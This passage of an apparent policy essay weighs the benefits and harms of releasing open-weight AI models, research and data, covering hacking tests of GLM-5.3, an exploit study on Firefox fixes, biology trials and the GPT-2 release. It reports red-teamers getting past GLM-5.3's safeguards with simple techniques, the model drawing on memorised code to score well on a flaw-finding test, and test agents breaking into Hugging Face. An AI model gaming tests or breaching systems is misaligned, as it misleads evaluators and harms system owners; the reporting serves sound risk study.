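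Companies that build products on AI models gain directly. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. Whether Lindy passes any of that saving on to its customers depends on how hard it has to compete for them. Whether the companies that host models pass on their gains also depends on competition. In 2025 OpenRouter's customers could get DeepSeek-V3 from 16 different companies, but GPT-5 only from OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, which helps explain why the open-weight model was so much cheaper. K3's licence could weaken this effect, because large hosts need Moonshot's agreement before they can sell access to the model.

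For someone who only wants to chat with an AI, the release of another open-weight model may change very little. Nagle and Yue cite a survey-based estimate that chatbots such as ChatGPT give consumers benefits worth 97 billion dollars beyond what they pay. Much of that comes from closed models with free versions. The release gives these users one more option and may discourage their current supplier from raising prices.

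### Skill, intermediaries and poorer countries

Bostrom thought that free software might make people's standard of living somewhat more equal, as long as they had the hardware and skill to use it. But he added that open source software may suit technically sophisticated users better than commercial software does. If it displaced commercial products, people with both low incomes and few technical skills might not be better off.

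The evidence supports him for people who run models themselves. Companies often needed specialised knowledge to make even ordinary free software work, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *Capturing Value From Free Digital Goods* noted. In Mozilla's survey, developers got open models into production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, a gap Mozilla attributed to poor tools rather than weak models. Teams that had given up on open models were more likely than those still using them to report operational difficulties, but the two groups hardly differed on cost, as one would expect if skill were the scarce resource.

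But Bostrom also pointed out that openness can make products that use AI cheaper, and buying a product takes much less skill than building one. The hosts on OpenRouter do the difficult work of running the models, and companies like Lindy turn them into products office workers can use. His caveat therefore applies much less to price savings than to private hosting and adaptation, which require expertise or the money to hire it. The displacement he worried about hasn't happened so far either, since use of closed models has kept growing.

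There is less evidence about low-income countries. The regions in Mozilla's survey table don't include Africa, and token counts don't measure the incomes of the people who benefit. Mozilla does give one encouraging example, of farmers in East Africa who can point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without any signal. The model is small enough to fit on the phone, so it works where a model available only over the internet could not. The farmers don't need a server, a subscription or any knowledge of how the model works.

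That example involves a small, specialised model, and publishing one the size of K3 would not have the same effect. To benefit from K3, a farmer would need an internet connection and somebody willing to pay for each request. A job like the one above costs 90 cents, which is a minor expense for an American company but a serious one for a person living on a few dollars a day. The more promising route may be for a local developer to use the large model to help train a small one that runs on a cheap phone.

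## Estimating harm from misuse, and who bears it

The harm from each month of access, H in the earlier formula, is harder to estimate than the savings, because developers publish their prices but there is no public list of the crimes each AI model has helped with. When a criminal runs a model on private hardware, its developer has no record of the use. Most victims have never used the model, so adding up its users' gains and losses misses much of the damage.

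### The marginal risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a method for estimating how much harm open weights add. Once weights are public, the developer can't take them back or see what people do with their copies. Nor can it stop anyone from retraining a copy to remove its safeguards, meaning the training and filters that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. The method has six steps, which fraudulent emails can illustrate:

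1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. A lone fraudster who writes tailored emails to steal passwords is a different threat from a spy agency that does the same.
2. Establish the existing risk, meaning how much of this fraud goes on without open models.
3. Establish the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws against fraud.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. If filters block most fraudulent emails whether a person or a model wrote them, a model that writes more of them may add little.
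5. Work out how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk, perhaps using the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example that filters will improve as fast as the emails do.

The answer at step four depends on whether one compares the open model with a world that has no such model or with the same model sold as a closed service. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that the closed service would be safe, since its safeguards can fail too.

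They used the six steps to grade seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and judged six of them incomplete. They concluded that those six could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk, not that the studies were wrong or the dangers small. In their own preliminary analysis of two kinds of misuse, they thought open models added little risk when used to search for software flaws, but considerable risk when used to make sexual images of real people. Some of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or distribute open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, though most of the others were at universities or non-profit groups.

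The framework estimates H but leaves out the benefits, so it isn't enough to decide whether to release. It also can't cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

### Hacking before the latest open models

A spy agency has its own experts and tools, so it gains relatively little from a public release. The added harm is more likely to come from small criminal groups and lone hackers who have the motive but lack the skill.

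Such people already had a lot of help. For years anyone has been able to use fuzzing tools, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it crash, and Metasploit, a free package for testing a network's defences. Security researchers could find many of the same flaws as Anthropic's Mythos without using an advanced model, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Defenders put several barriers between an intruder and anything valuable, so one flaw is rarely enough, and many companies pay outsiders to report flaws.

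In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used an open model to automate the search for flaws in software. Their low estimate of harm also depended on their stated assumptions that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions looked reasonable when open models were bad at hacking.

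### Tests of GLM-5.3

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, an open-weight model launched in August 2026, cast doubt on these assumptions. Anthropic found that it produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI safety institute found that it was more than twice as good as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

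CAISI, the American government's testing centre, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far but put it about four months behind the leading American systems. GLM-5.3 also trailed Mythos 5 at building attacks in Z.ai's own results, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

The security firm Irregular built 13 simulated scenarios, based partly on real incidents, to test whether GLM-5.3 could carry out a whole attack. In each, the model had to choose a route, complete a series of steps that depended on one another, and recover when something failed. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, but the scenarios were not identical, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

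"At least once" is a generous standard, because a model that fails nine times and succeeds on the tenth attempt still passes. That may be realistic for a criminal who can easily try many targets, but against an alert defender the nine failures could reveal the attacker.

Irregular also found a problem with a common way of testing whether models can find flaws. Its researchers inserted flaws into open source code and checked whether GLM-5.3 noticed them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model drew on code it remembered from training in about 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot an inserted flaw by noticing what has changed, but this doesn't help it find flaws that were already in the original. In some runs the memory only supported a conclusion the model had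 already reached, so the results may exaggerate its skill but still have some value. Irregular has seen closed models do the same.

GLM-5.3's safeguards did little to prevent misuse in any of these tests. The Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen write that Z.ai said it had added several protections, including systems to screen risky requests and training to reject malicious tasks. But the model refused none of Irregular's tasks. Fasano and colleagues, who tested it for Anthropic, got past its safeguards in 64 to 100% of attempts with simple techniques. The same techniques did not work against Anthropic's own protected models, but Anthropic had chosen them and knew its own defences well, so this comparison deserves less weight than the result for GLM-5.3. Z.ai's screening systems also don't come with the downloaded weights.

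All these testers have something at stake. Anthropic sells a competing product and had restricted access to Mythos on the grounds that such abilities were dangerous. CAISI belongs to a government that sees Chinese AI companies as rivals. Irregular earns money from testing AI models, and its customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.ai wanted to advertise its model. Yet nobody disputes that GLM-5.3 was a large improvement on earlier open-weight models, though the testers differ over how close it came to the best closed ones.

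### Attacking software before a fix arrives

Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the repaired program. Security specialists call this interval the patch gap. During it, an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw, then attack users who don't have the fix yet. In the past, few attackers could do this because it required either a lot of time and expertise or special access to an advanced closed model.

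In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, an Epoch AI study, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this on its own. For each of the six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October, they gave the model only information that was public when that version came out. The experiment imitated an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours per version and succeeded against all six, in one case after 12 hours. A Firefox user who opened the attacker's web page would have exposed files on their computer without clicking on anything.

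Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox altogether, including preliminary tests and work on a realistic environment. That is more than $16,000 for each of the six versions. The $1,000 figure applies to another attack by someone who already has everything working, and a beginner would pay more for the first one. Even so, a successful criminal group could easily afford $100,000.

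Epoch AI spent about as much trying to attack Google's Chrome browser and failed. Ament and colleagues did not find this very reassuring, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They did not say whether attackers or defenders have the advantage overall. Epoch AI had less reason than Anthropic to make GLM-5.3 look dangerous, because it doesn't sell a model or a security product, although AI companies have paid for some of its other work.

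The study is good evidence that an open-weight model gave less skilled people a new ability, but not evidence of harm, since the researchers attacked no real users. The attacks on the latest versions also relied on an unpublished flaw, and the study did some good by getting it fixed. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which repaired it on 27 October.

Defenders can respond by keeping fixes private until they are ready to release them, and by releasing them faster. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but an attacker who needs two days can still act before the next update. Keeping fixes private may also help less as models get better at reading compiled programs. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out fixes in Windows, whose source code is secret.

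### Recorded harm

We know much less about what criminals have done with open-weight models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that in June 2026, two months before GLM-5.3, researchers said many of the AI-made attacks they had seen in real use were still poor. Risky Business reported that in the same month the Five Eyes security agencies warned that AI was increasing "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats", but such a warning doesn't separate open models from closed ones.

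Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has worked on open models for years, argued more boldly in early October that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. GLM-5.3 had similar abilities, its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He did expect more break-ins, but as an acceleration of an existing trend rather than a sudden jump.

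Soon afterwards, in what some people called "Black October", a rush of critical flaws came to light in widely used software, including GitLab, a platform for managing code. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his position on 30 October. He largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it and said he was not a security expert. He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for a forced, expensive change in how the whole industry handles software. He also gave more credit to AI safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability without predicting catastrophe.

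One of Lambert's better arguments, that finding a flaw is only one step in doing harm, still stands. The attacker in Epoch AI's experiment would also have had to get Firefox users to visit the page. His argument from a quiet month was weaker, because companies often discover a break-in long after it happens and seldom learn which tools the intruder used. But the October disclosures are only weak evidence against him. A flaw often becomes public because a defender found it, so disclosures would rise whether attackers were becoming more dangerous or defenders were getting through their backlog.

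The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October shows how hard it is to attribute harm to a model. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). The thieves hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools, but the security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the other steps needed no AI. Nothing published about the theft shows that an open-weight model made it possible, so we can't add the loss to H.

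A rough calculation shows why attribution matters. By Nagle and Yue's figures, open-weight models saved their users 30 to 100 million dollars a month in 2025. If a serious break-in costs its victim 2 million dollars, 15 to 50 extra break-ins a month worldwide would cancel out those savings. One theft as large as Binance's would cancel out more than five years of them, even at the higher rate. The savings have probably grown since, and they leave out benefits such as privacy and research. But a few very large crimes could dominate the estimate of H, and nobody yet knows whether open-weight models have contributed to any.

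### What defenders gain

The ability that helps criminals find flaws in software also helps the software's owners repair them. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old. Of these, 1,097 were of medium to high severity, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). In a test by the security company Semgrep (2026), GLM-5.3 detected flaws in code about as well as Anthropic's closed Opus 4.8 and cost far less to run. Semgrep sells tools for checking code, so it benefits from interest in the subject but has no obvious reason to favour Z.ai.

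Counts like this need some caution. The software company noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) pointed out that in the paper that introduced CyberGym, a benchmark for finding software flaws, people checked 759 crashes and confirmed only nine new vulnerabilities. Z.ai may well have checked its findings more thoroughly before counting them. But someone has to do the checking, and on many open source projects that person is a volunteer.

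The organisations with early access to Mythos Preview would have had some of this help without GLM-5.3. An open-weight model adds the most for people outside that group, such as the maintainer of a small project or a security team in a country that American companies don't serve.

Open-weight models also help defenders whose requests closed models refuse. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which reportedly used an open-weight model to respond to the incident after closed models had refused to help. Hugging Face's business is distributing open models, so it had a strong incentive to publicise this. But the difficulty is real, because someone investigating an attack may have to ask about the same code and techniques as someone planning one, and a filter may not be able to tell them apart. Kapoor and colleagues raised the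 same problem in 2024, noting that using a closed model to search for flaws is not necessarily misuse.

Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends partly on time. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while defenders have to deal with all of them. But defenders know their own systems and can watch them for intruders, and once they repair a flaw, no attacker can use it against an updated system. If models can check new code before anyone installs it, defenders may eventually gain more. However, finding a flaw takes a model hours, and getting the repair to everyone can take weeks or years. This delay favours attackers in the first months after a release, which is why the time for preparation, P(m) in the earlier formula, matters so much for hacking.

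The gains and the harm are unevenly distributed. A large software company can run the model on its code every night and send out repairs in the morning. A small clinic with old software and no security staff may get none of those repairs, while the number of people able to attack it grows. Among ordinary users, those who update slowest are the most exposed. Firefox has about 200 million users, and if 5% of them install a fix late, 10 million people remain open to attack after the flaw becomes public.

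The money that criminals extort from the clinic is a transfer, since they gain what the clinic loses, but few people would count their gain as a benefit to society. Nobody gains from the cancelled appointments or the cost of rebuilding the computer system.

### Biological weapons

In biology, the main worry is that a model could give an untrained person the knowledge to cause an outbreak. Much of that information was already online in 2024. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from that year in which language models did not significantly improve access to it compared with the internet alone. They added that information might not be the main barrier to causing an outbreak.

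Later trials came closer to measuring how much a model helps. In its system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), Anthropic described a small trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants who used the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a larger trial of practical laboratory work, which randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. About 5% of those with the models (roughly four people) completed the core series of tasks, compared with 7% of those without (roughly five). The group with the models did better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The pooled results suggest that the models made success on a typical task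 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The two results are compatible, because a model can greatly improve a written plan without giving the reader the hands-on skill needed to carry it out and make people ill. But so few novices finished the series that the second trial could not have detected even a fairly large effect on completion. Both trials also used closed models from 2025. Given how far open-weight models usually lag behind closed ones, the best open-weight models of December 2026 are probably about a year ahead of those tested, so the trials don't show how much the newest releases add.

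Some defences against misuse do not depend on a downloaded model refusing to answer. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check their customers and refuse dangerous orders, and developers can leave hazardous biological data out of training.

Harm from misuse is hard to estimate mainly because the outcome people fear most is extremely unlikely and extremely harmful. If a release raises the monthly chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people by one in a million, the expected harm is ten deaths a month. If the increase is one in 10,000, it is 1,000 deaths a month. No trial with 153 novices can distinguish between these two probabilities, so any estimate of H for biology depends mostly on judgement. The gains would go to researchers, and perhaps later to patients. A pandemic could kill people anywhere, and would probably do the most harm in countries with weak health services, including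 many where few people can afford to use a leading model.

### Sexual images of real people

Kapoor and colleagues found the clearest added harm in sexual images that people make of others without their consent. People had long made such images with photo-editing software, and an earlier automated tool on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of women. Open image models made this much easier because users could adapt them to depict a particular person, then share the adapted version with others who had no technical skill. The developer of a closed model can at least try to block such requests, but users of an open model can easily get around its restrictions.

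We also have records of victims here, which are still mostly missing for hacking with open models and entirely missing for biology. By early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues had cited several incidents that clearly caused harm. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, later counted nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants for making images of identifiable people, which users had downloaded almost 15 million times. The study did not count the images people made with them, and not every image would have been sexual, but many of the variants were intended for making sexual images.

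Generated intimate images are harder to defend against than hacking, because no software update can protect the victim. Many of the models are small enough to run on a phone or laptop, and recalling every copy is impossible. Websites can refuse to host versions adapted to depict a real person, social media companies can remove the images, and legislators can punish those who make or share them. Stop NCII, a non-profit organisation, coordinates the removal of known images across several platforms. None of this works well in encrypted chats or on anonymous sites. Large numbers of generated child abuse images could also overwhelm the police.

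Since older models will stay in circulation, another image model of similar quality adds less harm than the first did. A much better model, or one that is much easier to adapt, could still add a lot of harm. Image models benefit designers, small studios and hobbyists, who save money or make things they couldn't before. The harm falls mostly on women, and 96% of the variants in the Oxford study depicted women.

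## Judging the publication of research and source code

People can use a model the day they download it, but to use the method in a research paper they have to understand it, write the code, pay for computing power and choose many settings, such as how far to adjust the weights at each step of training. This is partly why Krakovna thought papers safer to share than code. Source code falls somewhere between papers and models. The code for training a large model is little use without thousands of chips, but a tool that directs an existing model works as soon as someone runs it.

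A finding therefore tends to do less good and less harm than a model at first, but its effects can last much longer. The best open-weight model is usually out of date within months, whereas developers keep using a good method in later models. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Google's rivals still build on it. In the earlier formula, m becomes the time until somebody else would have published the same finding, and B and H grow as people learn to use it. Publishing a finding a year early also brings forward much of the work that others will base on it.

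Findings also spread when people change jobs. Of the researchers and senior engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to figures from Zeki that Fortune (2026) reported. So a laboratory that stops publishing may still pass ideas to its closest rivals, while universities and small companies, which can't afford to hire its staff, learn much less. Secrecy is also better at keeping findings from criminal gangs than from competitors.

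Bostrom saw this spread as a reason to worry less about openness in the early years. If the most advanced AI was still reasonably far off, ideas published then would have become widely known anyway by the time it arrived. This argument weakens as that time approaches.

### Whether a finding helps attackers or defenders more

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe analysed when publishing research makes misuse more likely and when it helps people prevent it. Suppose a researcher discovers how to imitate anyone's voice from a few seconds of recorded speech. The attackers would be fraudsters, and the defenders would be banks and ordinary people who answer the phone.

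Much depends on what each side already knows. If fraudsters have already found the method, they learn nothing from the paper, but it may alert the banks. If they haven't, the risk depends on whether they would read the paper and could turn it into a working tool. The banks have security staff who can do both, but most of their customers have never read a paper on machine learning.

Whether to publish also depends on how easily defenders can fix the weakness. Publication may lead more people to look for a solution, but a good one may not exist, or it may be hard to get to everyone who needs it. A bank can stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, but no software update will protect a grandfather who gets a call from someone who sounds like his granddaughter. So the same paper on voice cloning could help defenders against the first kind of fraud and attackers in the second.

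Shevlane and Dafoe also recommended judging a whole line of research together, because a single paper may add little to the one before it. The same problem arises when each developer compares its model only with the last release.

Computer security has customs for publishing dangerous findings. A researcher who discovers a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately, gives it time, often 90 days, to prepare a fix, and then publishes. Security specialists distrust "security through obscurity", the hope that a system is safe because attackers don't know how it works. Criminals may already know about the flaw, and the threat of publication pushes the maker to fix it. Once the fix is ready, the maker can send it to every user.

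People in AI borrowed both the vocabulary and the conclusions of computer security. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) used the term "zero-day", which describes a flaw that defenders have had no time to fix. OpenAI's report on GPT-2 ruled out security through obscurity as a strategy. Shevlane and Dafoe accepted that publishing software flaws often helps defenders, but argued that we can't assume the same of AI research. The weakness that AI research exposes may be in people or institutions, which are much harder to repair than a program.

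Research on GPT-2 supports them. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University asked people to judge news articles that the model had written. Many participants noticed errors or missing sources but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. Software that recognises machine-written text helped, but it was easy to weaken. One simple detector correctly classified 88% of samples when the machine-written text came from the smallest version of GPT-2 and 74% when it came from the largest, compared with 50% for guessing.

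*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, a 2019 OpenAI report by Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, noted that websites can look for suspicious behaviour, such as many accounts sharing one internet address. This defence works whether a person or a machine wrote the messages, so it doesn't require readers or detectors to get better at spotting machine-written text. Defenders may therefore be able to protect people without repairing the weakness itself.

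The comparison with software has also changed since 2019. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment showed that an open-weight model can now supply much of the skill needed to turn a published fix into an attack, so publishing software fixes has become riskier too. Some flaws in AI models are also as easy to fix as flaws in software. If a researcher publishes a way around a closed model's safeguards, the developer can change the model for all its customers at once, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do.

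Shevlane and Dafoe's doubt was therefore justified, but it also applies to parts of computer security. In both fields, publishing is safer when a fix will reach the people at risk before attackers can use the information.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI published a paper describing the method and released the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 is nearly 1,900 times that size. OpenAI held back the three larger versions, along with the training data and training code, because it feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it also wanted to start a discussion among machine learning researchers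 about publication.

OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in May, along with sample text from all four versions so that others could build detectors. The 774-million version followed in August and the full model in November. During those nine months, four outside institutions studied the risks. One of them, the Middlebury Institute, trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and found that it could then produce text consistent with an extremist ideology.

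OpenAI also watched online forums known for disinformation and organised hate. Some users discussed misusing GPT-2, but they seemed to know little about machine learning, and OpenAI found little sign of anyone writing code to do it. The discussions had declined by mid-May, and OpenAI attributed them to the media attention after its own announcement. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that watching forums can't reveal what skilled criminals or governments are doing, and knew that several governments had experimented with the model. The largest version also wasn't public during most of this period, so the lack of misuse doesn't show that releasing it in February would have been safe.

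Language researchers reacted mostly negatively to OpenAI's decision to withhold the model, Howard reported. Some complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it only for publicity. The machine learning researcher Anima Anandkumar accused the company of using the danger as clickbait, according to Zeus News. Others said it was creating "mass hysteria" about AI, according to IAPP's *Decision to withhold algorithm creates ethics discussion in AI*.

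GPT-2 was a notable advance, contrary to the claim that it was nothing special. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* cited its result on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the next word in a long passage. The usual measure is perplexity, roughly the number of words among which a model's prediction is split, so lower is better. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-2 scored 8.6 and the previous best system scored 99. People score about 1 or 2.

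A better criticism was that a developer can't keep a model scarce for long after explaining how to build it. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish his version, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two others at Brown University published their replication in August, partly to show that it was possible. So by withholding its largest model, OpenAI delayed public access to something similar by about six months, and the last three months of withholding it achieved little. OpenAI couldn't have worked this out in February, because it didn't know how soon other laboratories would publish similar systems, and later it could find out little about how the replications were going.

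Judging by what OpenAI found, the delay probably prevented little harm, but it also had few downsides and gave researchers time to build detectors. During such a delay, the developer also has to keep the withheld model secure. In 2022 the weights of the image model Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days into a similar staged release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Safety research that makes models more useful

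The case for publishing looks easier to make when the research is about AI safety. Bostrom wrote that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't lead to too much openness of other kinds. A team can easily test whether its system performs well but has fewer chances to discover that it is unsafe, so the team can more easily fool itself about safety than about performance. Outsiders can correct these mistakes. They may also care more about safety than the developer's staff do, because the benefits of safety go to everyone rather than to the developer alone.

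Reinforcement learning from human feedback shows how hard it can be to meet Bostrom's condition. People look at pairs of a model's answers and choose the better one. A second model learns from these choices to score new answers by how much people will probably like them. Training then adjusts the first model's weights so that its answers score higher.

Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of the technique in 2017, partly for safety reasons. People often can't write down exactly what they want an AI to do but can recognise it when they see it. In one experiment, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices, without anyone writing a formula for a good backflip. Researchers still classify the technique as work on alignment, the effort to make AI do what people intend, as *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025)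 does.

Training with human feedback also turned out to be very good for business. In 2022 OpenAI used it to train models based on GPT-3. Human raters preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way and launched it later that year.

More careful editing of the 2017 paper would not have prevented this. A model that does what people want is safer in some respects, and it's also what customers pay for. So publishing the technique was not unambiguously good by Bostrom's condition, though it may still have been right. Developers could have got part of the same benefit by training models on worked examples of people following instructions, so keeping the technique secret might have delayed useful chatbots only a little. Publication also let outsiders discover the technique's faults,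 including its tendency to produce models that tell people what they want to hear. Much of the verdict depends on whether the faster progress was itself harmful.

One way to apply Bostrom's condition is to ask whether a company that cared nothing about safety would want the result. Such a company would have paid well for human feedback training. It would have little use for a paper showing that a popular safety test misses dangerous behaviour, or for a control method that makes a model slower. A developer can therefore publish results like these two without helping rivals much.

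Publishing safety research can also help attackers. When OpenAI released the code of a detector that recognised text from the largest GPT-2 model with about 95% accuracy, it acknowledged that people could use the detector to learn how to evade it. Publication may still have been worthwhile, since it let others test and improve the detector.

### What leading laboratories still publish

In February 2024 Semafor reported that the top AI companies were asking employees to keep their advances secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing. By April 2025 Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and its researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), a repost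 of a Financial Times report.

Broader studies also suggest that openness has declined. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found some evidence that published AI research fell overall between 2023 and 2024, with an especially steep drop at DeepMind. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concluded that frontier laboratories were disclosing less.

Counts of papers can exaggerate the decline, because companies now announce much of their work in blog posts and technical reports. According to a Science article reposted by Roughly Daily, a team led by John Ioannidis counted papers from 317 AI companies, each worth more than a billion dollars, but left out such posts and reports. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, argued in the article that the format matters less than whether a company releases enough code, data or weights for others to check its work. The team also found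 that Chinese companies consistently published more papers than American ones, so the growing secrecy is not universal.

Safety research as a whole has grown quickly. At the conferences covered by *Whose Safety?* (2026), the number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers. These figures include universities, so we can't tell from them whether the leading laboratories are publishing more. Most of the papers relied on benchmarks or on examining the inside of models, and few used evidence from people, audits or systems in everyday use. Developers of closed models hold much of that evidence, and outside researchers can't replace it by writing more papers.

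Many people build on the research that the companies do publish. Their papers on generative AI from 2020 to March 2025 received an average of 78 citations each, according to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. Some of those citations are due to the companies' fame, but if the companies stop publishing, the field probably loses more than the number of missing papers suggests.

Withholding a model also prevents outsiders from correcting mistakes about it. In the first Cornell study, people found articles from the two largest versions of GPT-2 credible about 75% of the time, a rate similar to that of real New York Times articles. But the researchers had picked the most readable 3 or 4 of every 20 articles. In a second study, they had a program select the articles and tested a wider range of the output, which better showed what a spammer could automate. OpenAI had also reported that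 its second-largest model sometimes wrote better text than the largest, and it corrected this impression after the follow-up work. Nobody outside the company could have done these studies without access to the models. Such checks are still needed because Stanford HAI found that independent tests do not always confirm what developers report.

Developers can instead give selected outside reviewers access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2026 that outside reviewers should be able to publish their main findings unedited, and OpenAI soon said much the same. But two anonymous sources told Reuters that, until at least 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what reviewers could publish, according to a summary by Stan (2026), *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. The companies feared that reviewers would reveal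 trade secrets or take them to a rival.

Anthropic said that reviewers it has worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said that it usually removes confidential details but doesn't want to approve whole reports, and that reviewers may disclose when it has made large cuts. Under these terms, reviewers can still warn the public. But readers can't replicate the findings without the technical details, so they have to trust the reviewers.

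### Questions to answer before publishing

The researcher with a method for imitating voices should first ask other research groups, instead of guessing, how soon somebody else would publish it. If three groups are about to publish, keeping it secret will achieve very little. If nobody else is close, the researcher needs to know who could turn the paper into a working tool, and should assume that those people have a capable AI model to help. If the researcher withholds the method and others publish it within weeks, that is a sign of having been too cautious. If a free program that needs no skill appears soon after publication, the researcher probably underestimated the attackers.

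An answer about defence should name the people who will act. "Banks will adapt" is too vague for the researcher to check, so the answer should be as specific as "these five banks will stop accepting voices as proof of identity by March". If none of the five has changed anything by then, the paper has so far helped mainly the fraudsters. When the finding is a safety technique, the researcher should also look at who builds on it. If most of those people are using it to improve commercial products, the spillover was larger than expected.

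It may be possible to publish the warning without the method. The researcher could release sample recordings and figures for how often listeners were fooled, and give the code only to the banks and a few independent reviewers. Most readers then couldn't check the result, and if even the reviewers can't tell whether the claim is true, the researcher has withheld too much. But it's easier to publish the code later than to withdraw it once it's public.

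Finally, the researcher should consider who benefits from the decision. Academics gain reputation by publishing, and companies gain an advantage over rivals by staying silent, so both can find good reasons for what they already wanted to do. Bostrom remarked that most groups will probably think themselves exceptionally altruistic and safety-minded whether or not they are. A company that says it withholds research for safety deserves suspicion if the papers it holds back are mostly those that would help its competitors.

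## Judging the release of datasets

Bostrom dealt with datasets in a footnote. He thought sharing them was much like sharing research or code, except that developers sometimes have to protect people's privacy. He added that many datasets matter mainly for one application and do little for AI research in general, because researchers can use others instead. Labelled X-rays, for example, help people who build programs for reading X-rays, but someone testing a new training method could just as well use photographs of cats.

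That no longer describes the text that developers use to train language models. A model learns grammar, programming and chemistry from the same web pages, so a text collection has no single application. Such a collection is still fairly easy to replace, because anyone can copy the public web and several large collections are free to download. Some biological data, such as measurements of how mutations change a virus, have a narrow use but can be replaced only by repeating the laboratory work. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on a report from the US National Academies, describes biological data as the leading indicator of what AI will soon be able to do, and says that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences. In the earlier formula, m might be a few weeks for a collection of web pages and several years for a set of experiments.

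### What open data adds to open weights

Without the training data, outsiders have to infer what a model learned from. *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (Tu, 2026) tested whether models given the start of little-studied bacterial proteins could predict the next amino acid, the building block of proteins. Only the latest Claude models could, and they failed when Tu shuffled the sequence. They also succeeded on 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026, after the models' training had ended. This is good evidence that Anthropic trained them on many protein sequences, but people would need the training data to check which databases it used or whether it left out dangerous viruses, because a test on bacterial proteins can't show either.

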